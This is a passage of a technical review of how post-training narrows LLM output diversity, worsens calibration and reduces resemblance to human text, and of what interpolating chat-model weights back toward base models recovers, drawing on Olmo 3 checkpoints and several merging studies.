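Studying how a property returns along the path requires first knowing how much of it post-training removed. Comparing a base model with its chat release shows this without averaging any weights. The comparison gives the two ends of the curve but no points between them. Where a developer has also released checkpoints from the middle of post-training, the same method can show which stage caused the loss, which affects how to interpret a sweep.

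### Output diversity in Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI released a checkpoint of its Olmo 3 models after every stage of post-training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared 13 of these checkpoints, all descended from one base model with about 7 billion weights. The Think models write out their reasoning before answering. They went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then direct preference optimization (DPO), then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The Instruct models answer directly and went through the same stages, with supervised data from a wider range of sources. The six RL-Zero models skipped SFT and DPO, so their reinforcement learning started from the base model.

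Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, ranging from summaries and code to short stories and questions about contested values. They scored only the final answers, not the reasoning traces. Average diversity on the embedding-based measure was 0.32 for the base model, 0.12 for the final Think model and 0.11 for the final Instruct model.

They also report the Vendi score, which turns the same similarities into an effective number of different answers. It divides the matrix of cosine similarities between n answers by n, finds the eigenvalues μ, and computes

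$$V = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i \mu_i \ln \mu_i\Bigr)$$

A set of sixteen identical answers scores 1, and a set made up of two unrelated groups of eight identical answers scores 2. The base model averages about 3.4, and the final Think and Instruct models average about 1.8.

The checkpoints in between show where diversity fell. The figures below are percentages of the base model's embedding-based diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

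| Line | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at reinforcement learning | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

Think and Instruct end up with nearly the same diversity, but Think's loss comes almost entirely at SFT, while Instruct has a second large loss at DPO. Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's early loss to its two teachers, whose answers resemble each other, and suggest that DPO had little effect on Think's diversity because little remained. This is plausible, but the two lines differ in more than their number of teachers. On IFEval and on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, Instruct lost more at SFT than Think did.

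The Instruct line's supervised training started from the Think-SFT checkpoint, so its diversity first fell to 38% of the base model's, then rose to 62%, and then fell again to 39% and 34%. Further training on more varied examples can evidently restore some diversity without using the base model's weights.

All the models sampled at a temperature of 0.6, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0. The lower setting reduced the base model's diversity by 11%, so the comparison slightly understates the gap.

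RL-Zero's 93% is less impressive than it looks, because most of these models improved little at following instructions. They average 49% on IFEval, against 45% for the base model and 79% for Think. RL-Zero-IF, which was rewarded for following checkable instructions, improved more. It scores 60%, which is 44% of Think's gain over the base model, and its answers to the IFEval prompts are more varied than the base model's (0.397 against 0.349). But on the open-ended requests in the Alpaca dataset, its diversity drops from 0.319 to 0.176, and a judge model preferred its answers to the base model's only 33% of the time. RL-Zero-IF therefore shows that a model can improve at following instructions without losing diversity on a narrow test, but this result did not carry over to ordinary requests.

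Word-level diversity often moved in the opposite direction. On story prompts, the base model scores 0.23 for distinct word sequences and the final Think model scores 0.80, while embedding-based diversity falls from 0.54 to 0.20. The Think model's stories vary in wording but have much the same content. A weight sweep that counted only distinct word sequences on these prompts would therefore show diversity falling as the weights moved back toward the base model. The low temperature explains a small part of the word-level gap, since the base model's score rises to 0.36 at a temperature of 1.0.

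Changing the weights would be the wrong remedy if the uniformity came from the format of the answers. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by inserting an empty reasoning block, which made the Think models answer directly. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, accuracy fell by 18 points and diversity stayed at 0.05. They conclude that the collapse lies in the weights and that suppressing the reasoning never restores diversity. But in their own results on summaries of Reddit posts, the final Think model's diversity doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, while its win rate against reference summaries fell from 38% to 13%. The weights are still the main cause on most tasks, but a change of format partway along a sweep could be mistaken for a recovery of diversity due to the weights.

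### Lost variety and lost errors

Some of the variety that post-training removed consisted of wrong answers, and losing those is an improvement. For example, a model that gives 16 different wrong totals for a sum is more diverse than one that always gets it right. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, both over all answers and over the correct ones alone. Diversity lost among the correct answers is real narrowing, and the rest of the loss comes from making fewer errors. The table shows results on four of the tasks for the base model and the final Instruct model.

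| Task | Base, all answers | Base, correct only | Instruct, all answers | Instruct, correct only | Narrowing as a share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 91% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.078 | 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (coding) | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.069 | 0.058 | 62% |
| HumanEval (coding) | 0.411 | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.091 | 10% |

The last column is the drop among correct answers divided by the drop among all answers. The paper's text gives somewhat different shares, including 83% for IFEval and 38% for MBPP. The MBPP figure looks like an error, since the paper's scores imply 62% for Instruct and 65% for Think.

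The HumanEval row needs more caution because the base model solved only 23 of the 164 problems in 16 attempts, and its "correct only" score uses only those 23. They are probably the easiest problems, with the least room for different solutions, which would make the narrowing look smaller than it is.

These shares affect how to interpret a sweep. A rise in the diversity score on HumanEval could come mostly from bugs reappearing, while the same rise on IFEval prompts would come mostly from different valid answers.

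The narrowing also reduces the benefit of sampling several answers. Taking the most common of 16 answers raises the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56% to 80%. The Think model, already at 93%, gains 0.4 points, because its 16 answers are nearly always the same.

### Match to human text

Olmo 3's diversity scores compare a model's answers with each other, so they don't measure whether the answers resemble human writing. Kang and colleagues tested this by having models write the next human turn in five collections of dialogue: one from Reddit, two of real conversations with chatbots (WildChat and LMSYS-Chat), and two in which two people book services or plan a trip (MultiWOZ and DialOp). The Reddit results for six matched pairs are below, with the base model's value before the arrow and the chat model's after it.

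| Pair | Perplexity on human turns | Perplexity on own samples | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.2 → 23.2 | 19.3 → 6.9 | 0.965 → 0.695 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 10.7 → 13.4 | 17.2 → 10.4 | 0.966 → 0.900 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.7 → 36.8 | 17.9 → 2.9 | 0.956 → 0.414 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 12.9 → 32.2 | 16.5 → 2.8 | 0.967 → 0.773 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.5 → 129.9 | 23.3 → 3.8 | 0.957 → 0.752 |
| Qwen3-14B | 13.3 → 86.0 | 21.2 → 3.3 | 0.955 → 0.777 |

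The chat version of Llama-3.1-8B makes more confident next-token predictions than the base model but is worse at predicting what people write. Its entropy per token, estimated as the logarithm of its perplexity on its own samples, is 1.94 nats, compared with 2.96 for the base model. Its average negative log-likelihood per token on human turns is 3.14 nats, compared with 2.58 for the base model.

In all 30 comparisons across the five collections, the chat model has higher perplexity on human turns than its base model. In 28 of them it also has lower MAUVE. The exceptions are the two Qwen2.5 pairs on MultiWOZ, where MAUVE rises slightly, from 0.713 to 0.750 for the 14B model and from 0.710 to 0.717 for the 7B model.

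The size of the loss depends heavily on the measure. Qwen3-8B did far worse than Qwen2.5-7B on Reddit by perplexity, but much better by MAUVE. The Qwen3 perplexities may partly reflect the test itself, because these chat models normally reason before they reply and may give a low probability to any immediate reply, human or not. The base and chat models also received different prompts, so the gap between them combines the effects of the weights and the prompt. A sweep that keeps one format throughout could find a different gap.

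The base model doesn't match human text perfectly either. Kang and colleagues describe its perplexities on human turns and on its own samples as nearly equal, which is roughly true for Mistral-Small-24B on DialOp (10.9 and 12.0). But on WildChat, the same model has a perplexity of 3.6 on human turns and 9.0 on its own samples, so its samples are much less predictable than what people wrote. Base models' MAUVE scores also reach only 0.46 to 0.71 on the two task-oriented collections. Returning completely to λ = 0 would still leave a gap to human text on those two collections, and some averaged model might match people better than either endpoint.

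In DialOp, the simulated user has a private list of preferences for a trip, and chat models mention too many of them at once. People average 0.9 preferences per turn, base models 0.9 to 1.2, and chat models 2.8 to 6.6. In one example, the other speaker opens by asking how the user is doing. The human and the base model return the pleasantry, while the chat model immediately asks for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating.

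The study also supports the Olmo result in other model families. With eight continuations per Reddit thread, the Vendi score is 6.2 to 6.5 for the base models and 3.3 to 5.1 for the chat models. Word-level diversity also falls, whereas Olmo's rose on stories. For Qwen2.5-14B, the share of distinct two-word sequences drops from 0.96 to 0.85. One likely reason for the difference from Olmo is that base models tend to repeat themselves in long texts, particularly at low temperatures, and have less opportunity to do so in a short comment.

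### Calibration

Studies of calibration agree that chat models are often overconfident but disagree about which training stage is responsible. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) found that Anthropic's larger base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. A quick side experiment in the paper tested a model after RLHF. Its calibration was very poor, but dividing its logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations.

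This adjustment raises each probability to the power 1/2.5 and rescales the results to sum to 1, so probabilities of 94% and 6% become 75% and 25%. The geometric mixture of a chat model and its base model would do the same at λ = 0.4 if the base model assigned every option equal probability. A real base model assigns some options higher probability than others, so mixing can also change which answer is most likely, which a temperature never does. Temperature is therefore a useful baseline for a sweep. If it repairs calibration as well as averaging the weights does, calibration alone is no reason to average them. However, Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature could repair.

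Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, trained LLaMA-7B themselves to separate the effects of each stage. Supervised fine-tuning on instructions generally worsened calibration, and more passes through the data worsened it further. Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers generated by a GPT model, damaged calibration more than OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote. Applying RLHF to the Alpaca-tuned model did not significantly increase calibration error further.

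Besides multiple-choice questions, they scored predictions of the next token in ordinary text and of the first token of names in Wikipedia. Calibration changed in broadly the same way on all of these tasks during post-training. This is some evidence, from only one small model, that ECE over answer options also reflects calibration on running text.

Zhu and colleagues found that RLHF did not harm calibration, but this may be because they ran that stage with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. In their supervised fine-tuning experiments, LoRA prevented most of the damage to calibration, and longer training often changed the ECE by only about 0.001.

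Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute poor calibration to preference tuning. They report an ECE between 14.2% and 20.1% for models tuned by RLHF or DPO, which they explain by "preference collapse". If 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, a model tuned on such comparisons tends to give A much more than 60% of the probability it divides between the two. On a multiple-choice question, the same tendency concentrates probability on one option, whether or not it is correct.

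Xiao and colleagues' results are compatible with Zhu and colleagues' if preference tuning harms calibration only in models whose calibration is not already poor. Olmo's diversity followed the same pattern, as DPO lowered it by 23 points in Instruct and only 4 in Think. The Alpaca model was already overconfident when RLHF began, so a small further change would not be surprising. Testing this explanation on a public chat model would require its supervised checkpoint.

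Xiao and colleagues improved calibration without returning to the base model. They fine-tuned the preference-tuned models further on questions and answers from particular fields, which cut the ECE to between 2.4% and 6.5%. They chose this approach because often only the final model is available. They also prove that an idealised model, one that can represent any distribution, can be well calibrated without losing accuracy, up to the highest accuracy that a perfectly calibrated model can reach.

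### Training order and the straight path

These stage-by-stage results make it tempting to read a weight sweep as training in reverse, with preference tuning undone first and supervised fine-tuning last. The formula rules this out. If Δ_SFT, Δ_DPO and Δ_RL are the changes that the successive stages made to the weights, the averaged model is

$$\theta(\lambda) = \theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,(\Delta_{\text{SFT}} + \Delta_{\text{DPO}} + \Delta_{\text{RL}})$$

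At λ = 0.75, the model has lost a quarter of the weight change from each post-training stage. Reversing the training would instead undo all of the reinforcement learning before any earlier stage, and would pass through the supervised checkpoint, θ_base + Δ_SFT. The straight path between the chat and base weights misses that checkpoint unless the later stages moved the weights along the same line as supervised fine-tuning.

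The same holds for probabilities if the network is nearly linear along the path. The geometric mixture then splits into one factor per stage:

$$p_\lambda \propto p_{\text{base}} \left(\frac{p_{\text{SFT}}}{p_{\text{base}}}\right)^{\lambda} \left(\frac{p_{\text{DPO}}}{p_{\text{SFT}}}\right)^{\lambda} \left(\frac{p_{\text{RL}}}{p_{\text{DPO}}}\right)^{\lambda}$$

Each factor is the change one training stage made to the probabilities, and λ weakens all of them equally. A property can therefore return smoothly along the path even if a single stage removed it, which is how Think lost most of its diversity.

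The difference matters for the trade-off between diversity and instruction following, because the stages that gave Olmo's Instruct model its abilities are not always the ones that reduced its diversity.

| Score | Base | Instruct-SFT | Instruct-DPO | Instruct, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity, % of base | 100 | 62 | 39 | 34 |
| IFEval, % | 44.7 | 78.7 | 78.7 | 82.1 |
| WildBench | −2.0 | 4.5 | 5.2 | 6.1 |
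| Win rate against base on Alpaca prompts, % | 50 (by definition) | 48.7 | 73.9 | 66.3 |

Going back from the final model to Instruct-SFT recovers 42% of the lost diversity and keeps 91% of the IFEval gain. If both scores changed in proportion to λ on the straight path from the final model to the base model, recovering 42% of the lost diversity would keep only 58% of the IFEval gain. The actual scores on that path may be better or worse than this, and a sweep of λ using these same checkpoints would show which.

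On Alpaca's open-ended requests, however, the judge rated Instruct-SFT no better than the base model, so the whole gain there came from the later stages. Going back to Instruct-SFT also recovers only 9% of the lost diversity on the IFEval prompts, and most of the recovery is on other tasks. Averaging the final model with Instruct-SFT instead of with the base model would weaken only the effects of DPO and reinforcement learning and leave the supervised training in place.

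## Weight sweeps scored on calibration

The main evidence on calibration between the endpoints comes from Hu and colleagues, who posted their paper in October 2025 and revised it in July 2026. They give full curves for seven pairs of base and chat models: Gemma-3 (4B, 12B and 27B), Qwen2.5 (1.5B, 3B and 7B) and Llama-3.1-8B. They tested nine intermediate values of λ with two or three merging methods per pair, for a total of about 180 merged models.

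### How the sweep measures confidence

Hu and colleagues scored every model with the LM Evaluation Harness, an open-source testing program, and took most settings from the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open-weight models. Prompts included five solved examples for each MMLU-Pro question, three for each BBH question, and none for GPQA questions.

On these three tests, the harness takes the most probable listed option as the answer instead of having the model write one. The confidence is that option's share of the total probability of the listed options. For GPQA, the leaderboard normally adjusts the scores for the length of each option before picking the answer. Hu and colleagues dropped this adjustment because it can select an option other than the most probable one, and the confidence would then be for a different answer from the one selected.

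MMLU-Pro has ten options per question and GPQA has four, so guessing scores about 10% and 25%. No model in the sweep gets more than 39% on GPQA, so it mostly tests whether confidence stays low when a model doesn't know the answer. GPQA's largest version has only 546 questions, which gives a standard error on accuracy of about two percentage points, compared with less than half a point for MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000.

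### The MMLU-Pro curves

The table gives the ECE of three of the SLERP sweeps, with the recovered share in brackets.

| λ | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (chat) | 0.533 (0) | 0.451 (0) | 0.191 (0) |
| 0.9 | 0.430 (0.20) | 0.277 (0.45) | 0.064 (0.96) |
| 0.8 | 0.395 (0.27) | 0.231 (0.57) | 0.059 (1.00) |
| 0.7 | 0.352 (0.36) | 0.192 (0.67) | 0.054 (1.04) |
| 0.5 | 0.265 (0.53) | 0.148 (0.78) | 0.049 (1.08) |
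| 0.3 | 0.173 (0.71) | 0.110 (0.88) | 0.052 (1.05) |
| 0.1 | 0.079 (0.89) | 0.074 (0.97) | 0.055 (1.03) |
| 0 (base) | 0.024 (1) | 0.063 (1) | 0.059 (1) |

Gemma-3-12B's calibration error rises almost linearly from the base model to λ = 0.9, by 0.035 to 0.055 for each 0.1 increase in λ, and then by 0.103 over the last 0.1. Qwen2.5-7B's error grows slowly near the base model, faster near the chat model, and then jumps by 0.174 over the last 0.1. Llama-3.1-8B's error is flat except over the last 0.1.

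Whether recovery is gradual or sudden seems to depend on the model family. The first tenth of the path from the chat model back to the base model closes 19% to 31% of the calibration gap for the three Gemma models, 45% to 57% for the three Qwen models and 96% for Llama. The absolute drop in ECE over that tenth differs less between families. It is between 0.10 and 0.20 in all seven pairs, and 0.127 for Llama. That drop brings Llama almost to the base model's level, whereas Gemma-3-12B's ECE still has to fall by another 0.406 over the other nine tenths.

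The drop right beside the chat model is similar in size in every pair, so the chat endpoint could differ from the merges in something other than its weights. Gemma-3-12B's ToxiGen score also changed abruptly in this interval.

### The other two tests

The recovered shares on all three tests, again for the SLERP merges, are below.

| Pair | MMLU-Pro, λ = 0.9 | BBH, λ = 0.9 | GPQA, λ = 0.9 | MMLU-Pro, λ = 0.5 | BBH, λ = 0.5 | GPQA, λ = 0.5 |
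|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.48 | 0.21 | −0.20 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 1.08 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

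On every test, Gemma's calibration recovers gradually and Llama's recovers suddenly. The Qwen models have no consistent pattern. For Qwen2.5-3B, the first tenth of the path closes almost half of the gap on MMLU-Pro but makes calibration worse on GPQA, where the ECE rises from 0.347 to 0.379. Plain averaging and DARE-TIES give nearly the same ECE (0.372 and 0.373), so the increase is not specific to SLERP. The weights at λ = 0.9 are the same for every test, so the size of the first change in calibration must also depend on the questions and how the test presents them.

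At the midpoint, the recovered share is at least one half in 19 of the 21 cases. In the earlier worked example of geometric mixing, confidence had recovered only a third of its gap at λ = 0.5. Some of the difference arises because that example assumed that both models favour the same answer, which makes recovery slower. The large first step also contributes, as does a rise in accuracy along the path, which reduces the ECE of an overconfident model even if its confidence stays the same.

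The choice of merging method made little difference. For Gemma-3-12B at λ = 0.5, DARE-TIES gave an ECE of 0.282 on MMLU-Pro and SLERP gave 0.265. This comparison is a weak test because Hu and colleagues set DARE-TIES to keep 90% of the weight changes, which leaves the merge close to the plain average.

### Confidence inflation

Hu and colleagues trace the loss of calibration to confidence rising without a matching rise in accuracy. On GPQA, the average confidence of the Gemma models rises from around 40% in the base versions to over 90% in the chat versions, while their accuracy changes by about a point.

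Adding ECE to accuracy gives an estimate of average confidence for all the families. For Gemma-3-12B on GPQA, the estimate is 39% for the base model and 93% for the chat model, in line with the reported averages. For the other chat models, the estimates are 79% for Qwen2.5-7B, 63% for Qwen2.5-3B, 61% for Llama-3.1-8B and 51% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Confidence rose from base to chat in every pair, but only Gemma's rose above 90%.

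By the same calculation, most of the recovery in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-3B comes from lower confidence. Gemma-3-12B's ECE on MMLU-Pro falls by 26.8 points between the chat model and λ = 0.5. Higher accuracy accounts for 4.3 of those points, and the drop in average confidence from about 93% to 71% accounts for the other 22.5. For Qwen2.5-3B, a quarter of the improvement at λ = 0.9 comes from better answers.

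*The Alignment Tax* (2026) describes a similar effect in the entropy of a model's tokens. After RLHF, the entropy stays in a narrow range whether the answer is right or wrong. It still ranks right answers above wrong ones slightly better than chance (a score of 0.60, where chance is 0.5), but it no longer works as a probability.

### The accuracy peak

Some merges answer more questions correctly than either model they came from. The next table gives MMLU-Pro accuracy in percent, with the best of the nine SLERP merges for each pair.

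| Pair | Base | Chat | Best merge | λ of best merge | Gain over chat | Gain over better endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.94 | 29.80 | 30.56 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.35 | 39.82 | 44.25 | 0.4 | 4.43 | 1.90 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.39 | 47.80 | 51.91 | 0.5 | 4.11 | 2.52 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.73 | 28.08 | 29.35 | 0.8 | 1.27 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.12 | 32.77 | 37.82 | 0.9 | 5.05 | 5.05 |
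| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.55 | 43.07 | 45.82 | 0.7 | 2.75 | 2.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.72 | 37.72 | 37.72 | 0.9 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The paper's headline gain of more than 4 points is measured against the chat model. For the two larger Gemma models, the base model did better than the chat model, and the gain over the base model is about half as large. That gain is still well beyond sampling error, and Gemma-3-12B's accuracy rises and falls smoothly around its peak, which would be unlikely to happen by chance. The gains of less than a point are less certain.

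Hu and colleagues conclude that larger models benefit more, and more predictably, from merging. The Gemma results mostly fit this conclusion, but among the Qwen models the 3B version gains the most. The peaks for Qwen and Llama are at λ = 0.7 to 0.9, above the 0.4 to 0.5 that the paper gives as the stable optimum. The paper's suggested default of λ = 0.5 still works reasonably well on MMLU-Pro, where it beats both endpoints in six of the seven pairs.

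The peak is weaker on the other multiple-choice tests. On BBH, the best merge beats both endpoints in five pairs, not including Gemma-3-12B, by at most 1.8 points. On GPQA, it beats both endpoints in all seven pairs, but by only 0.3 to 1.9 points. Leads of that size would often occur by chance when picking the best of nine scores with a standard error of two points.

On the hardest problems in MATH, a set of high-school competition questions, accuracy does not peak between the base and chat models. The model has to write out a solution, and accuracy mostly climbs towards the chat model. Gemma-3-12B rises from 16.3% at the base model to 38.8% at λ = 0.4 and 55.8% at the chat model. Qwen2.5-7B's chat model scores 49.0%, but the merge at λ = 0.9 scores only 35.8%, so moving a tenth of the way back to the base model removes half of what post-training had added. A peak on MMLU-Pro therefore applies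 to picking an option immediately, without written reasoning. Chat models normally reason before answering such questions.

Hu and colleagues' sharp-minimum account is one explanation of the peak. A simpler one is that the merge acts somewhat like a vote between two models that make different mistakes. Suppose the correct answer is B. The base model gives options A, B and C probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, and the chat model gives them 0.05, 0.40 and 0.55, so both pick a wrong answer. Their geometric mixture at λ = 0.5 gives the options about 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30, so it picks the right answer and is less confident than the chat model. Comparing the accuracy of the weight average with that of a direct average of the two models' logits would show how much of the peak this explains.

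### What "Pareto-superior" refers to

The paper's title claims a "Pareto-superior frontier". One model Pareto-dominates another on a pair of measures if it is at least as good on both and better on at least one, so the claim depends on the pair of measures and the comparison model.

On MMLU-Pro, Gemma-3-12B's merge at λ = 0.4 has higher accuracy than the chat model (44.3% against 39.8%) and lower ECE (0.219 against 0.533). But the base model also beats the chat model on both measures, with 42.4% accuracy and an ECE of 0.024. The same is true of Gemma-3-27B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. In these pairs, someone who cared only about accuracy and ECE could use the base model instead of merging.

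Every Gemma and Qwen merge has a higher ECE on MMLU-Pro than its base model, so any gain in accuracy over the base model comes with worse calibration. Gemma-3-12B merged at λ = 0.4, for example, is 1.9 points more accurate than its base model, but its ECE is nine times as high. In contrast, nearly all of the Llama merges match or beat the base model's ECE and are more accurate. The Llama DARE-TIES merge at λ = 0.8 beats both the base and chat models on both measures, though its accuracy is only 0.15 points above the chat model's and its ECE only 0.002 below the base model's.

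The paper's graphs instead show the merges against the straight line between the two endpoints' scores. This line is a sensible minimum standard because it can be reached without merging. If one of the two models is chosen at random to answer each question, the expected accuracy is the weighted average of theirs and the ECE is no worse than the weighted average. Most of the merges are better than the line, but Gemma-3-4B's are not at λ = 0.8 and 0.9, although Hu and colleagues write that their merges strictly dominate it. At 0.8 the merge has an accuracy of 28.9% and an ECE of 0.468, while random choice could give the same accuracy with an ECE of about 0.35.

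The merged models' superiority does not hold for other pairs of measures. At λ = 0.4, Gemma-3-12B has better ECE on MMLU-Pro but loses 17 points of accuracy on MATH. The paper itself presents the curve for IFEval and calibration as a trade-off. The results support only the narrower claim that merging often improves both accuracy and calibration over the chat model on questions where the model picks an option immediately.

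### Limits of the measurement

Hu and colleagues call the loss of calibration universal, and in their tests the chat model is worse calibrated than its base model in every pair. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared eight pairs of base and chat models on a different task, sorting user requests by purpose without any examples. Calibration was worse in five of the chat models but better in the other three, and those three all appear in Hu and colleagues' sweep.

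| Pair | MMLU-Pro ECE, base → chat | Intent classification ECE, base → chat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.044 → 0.469 | 0.220 → 0.085 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.063 → 0.451 | 0.173 → 0.066 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.059 → 0.191 | 0.396 → 0.329 |

On the second task, moving the weights back towards the base model would presumably damage calibration. One possible reason for the reversal is that base models handle instructions poorly without examples, but GPQA also comes without examples and shows no reversal. Whatever the reason, the finding that calibration recovers as λ falls applies only to particular tests.

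*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six pairs of base and chat models and measured the effects of the weights and the prompt format separately. Instruction tuning raised ECE by 13.1 points on average, and applying the chat template raised it by another 2.7. Most of the increase in those models came from the weights, but a sweep that leaves out the template would miss part of the overconfidence that users encounter.

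Confidence over a list of options is also a narrow measure of calibration. In *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026), instruction tuning significantly worsened calibration on multiple-choice questions for many measures of uncertainty, but improved it for some measures on open-ended questions. The sweep doesn't measure calibration on running text either, although Zhu and colleagues' next-token test would work on the merged models.

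Each point on the curves comes from a single run, but a second run should give almost the same figure because scoring the options, unlike generating text, involves no random sampling. Rounding may add some error, since Hu and colleagues ran the models in BF16, a 16-bit number format. For weights near 0.05, BF16 values are about 0.00024 apart, and a tenth of a typical fine-tuning change can be smaller than that. The Gemma curves are smooth, which suggests that these rounding errors mostly cancel out.

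### A second sweep, with self-trained models

In *EpiCaR*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) applied the same averaging to three Llama-3 and three Qwen-3 models, in steps of 0.2. For the upper endpoint, they fine-tuned each starting model on its own correct solutions to MATH problems, a method called STaR, instead of using a public chat release. They also measured confidence differently, by asking the model whether its answer was correct after it had solved a problem and taking the probability of "yes" relative to "no".

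STaR changed the ECE by less than 0.03 in five of the six models, so there was almost nothing to recover in them. The exception is Qwen-3-4B. In the table below, AUROC is the probability that the model assigns higher confidence to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one.

| λ | ECE | Recovered share | Accuracy, % | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (STaR) | 0.273 | 0 | 43.20 | 0.765 |
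| 0.8 | 0.240 | 0.18 | 42.58 | 0.784 |
| 0.6 | 0.191 | 0.46 | 42.32 | 0.760 |
| 0.4 | 0.143 | 0.72 | 41.60 | 0.746 |
| 0.2 | 0.102 | 0.95 | 41.78 | 0.697 |
| 0 (starting model) | 0.093 | 1 | 40.66 | 0.676 |

Calibration returns gradually as the weights move from the tuned model toward the base model, with no jump near the tuned model and no peak in accuracy. This result comes from one model after one light form of training, so it doesn't establish what happens with public chat releases, but it does show that averaging weights doesn't necessarily cause a jump.

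A sweep that relies on ECE can miss a decline in how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Between λ = 0.8 and the starting model, ECE falls by more than half, but the AUROC column shows that this separation gets worse. On GPQA, where every model is right about a third of the time, a model could get a low ECE by giving every answer a confidence of about a third. Hu and colleagues' ECE curves therefore can't show whether the merged models' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

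Yeom and colleagues also tested a case in which training improves calibration. Their method, EpiCaR, trains the model to judge its wrong solutions as well as its right ones, and it cut the ECE of the 3B Llama model from 0.376 to 0.108. Averaging back towards the starting model raised the ECE steadily, to 0.167, 0.237, 0.301 and then 0.353. Averaging seems to restore the starting model's calibration gradually, whether that calibration is better or worse than the trained model's.

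### Temperature scaling as a rival

Dividing the logits by a constant temperature is a much simpler way to correct overconfidence, but Hu and colleagues prefer merging because a temperature can't raise accuracy, needs labelled examples from each task, and doesn't improve open-ended writing. The last objection is only partly right, because sampling at a higher temperature makes answers more varied, though somewhat worse.

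Rescaling needs labelled examples, which is a real drawback. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), temperature scaling worsened a LLaMA model's calibration on questions from outside the domain used to set the temperature, raising the ECE from 0.178 to 0.251. With suitable examples, rescaling can work very well. In *The Alignment Tax*, Platt scaling, which fits a curve from a model's raw scores to its rate of correct answers, cut the ECE from 0.182 to 0.021.

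Hu and colleagues argue the case without reporting temperature-scaled scores for their models, but Yeom and colleagues report some. For the STaR version of Qwen-3-4B, a temperature set on 500 held-out problems lowered the ECE from 0.273 to 0.154 and left accuracy unchanged at 43.2%. Merging did not improve on that ECE until λ = 0.4, where the ECE was 0.143 and accuracy had fallen by 1.6 points.

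## Weight sweeps scored on diversity and on match to human answers

The evidence on output diversity is more limited than that on calibration. Some comes from full sweeps whose results appear only as graphs, and some from single merges or experiments that return only part of the network to its base weights. There is one score for how well a merged model matches human answers.

### The NoveltyBench sweep

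Hu and colleagues tested their merges of the Gemma-3-12B base and chat models on the curated prompts of NoveltyBench, which counts the distinct answers among ten samples. They plotted distinctness against utility. They say the chat model gives few distinct answers and the base model's outputs are diffuse, while a merge in between has both high utility and high diversity. They call this another Pareto-superior frontier.

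The paper gives these results only as a graph, and its text doesn't say which λ did best. That isn't enough to calculate a recovered share or to say whether one step accounts for most of the gain. The sweep also covers only one model, whose calibration changed fairly steadily. Testing Llama-3.1-8B would be more interesting because it would show whether that model's diversity jumps near the chat model, as its calibration did.

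The graph's two axes, utility and distinctness, also partly measure the same thing. Utility combines novelty with quality, so a merge that gives more distinct answers of the same quality improves on both. High scores on both are therefore less impressive than they seem, and a separate quality score would be more informative.

*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) is closer to the Llama test. The researchers added a growing share s of an "instruction residual", the weight change that adds instruction following, to a version of Llama-3.1-8B. As s increased, the stories followed the prompt better, were complete more often, and contained less incoherence and commentary about the writing itself, but their diversity fell towards that of the chat model. The share s equals λ only if the residual is added to the original base model.

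The researchers then used reinforcement learning to make the stories more varied, which worked only if the model could keep its quality above a threshold. With s at 0.4 or below, the models never reached the threshold or soon fell back under it. The best starting points were from 0.5 to 0.9, where the models stayed above the threshold and became more diverse. At s = 1, the model started with the highest quality but had too little flexibility left to become much more diverse. The lower limit of the successful range depends on where the researchers set the threshold, so it doesn't mark a general point at which quality collapses.

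### Restoring one block of layers

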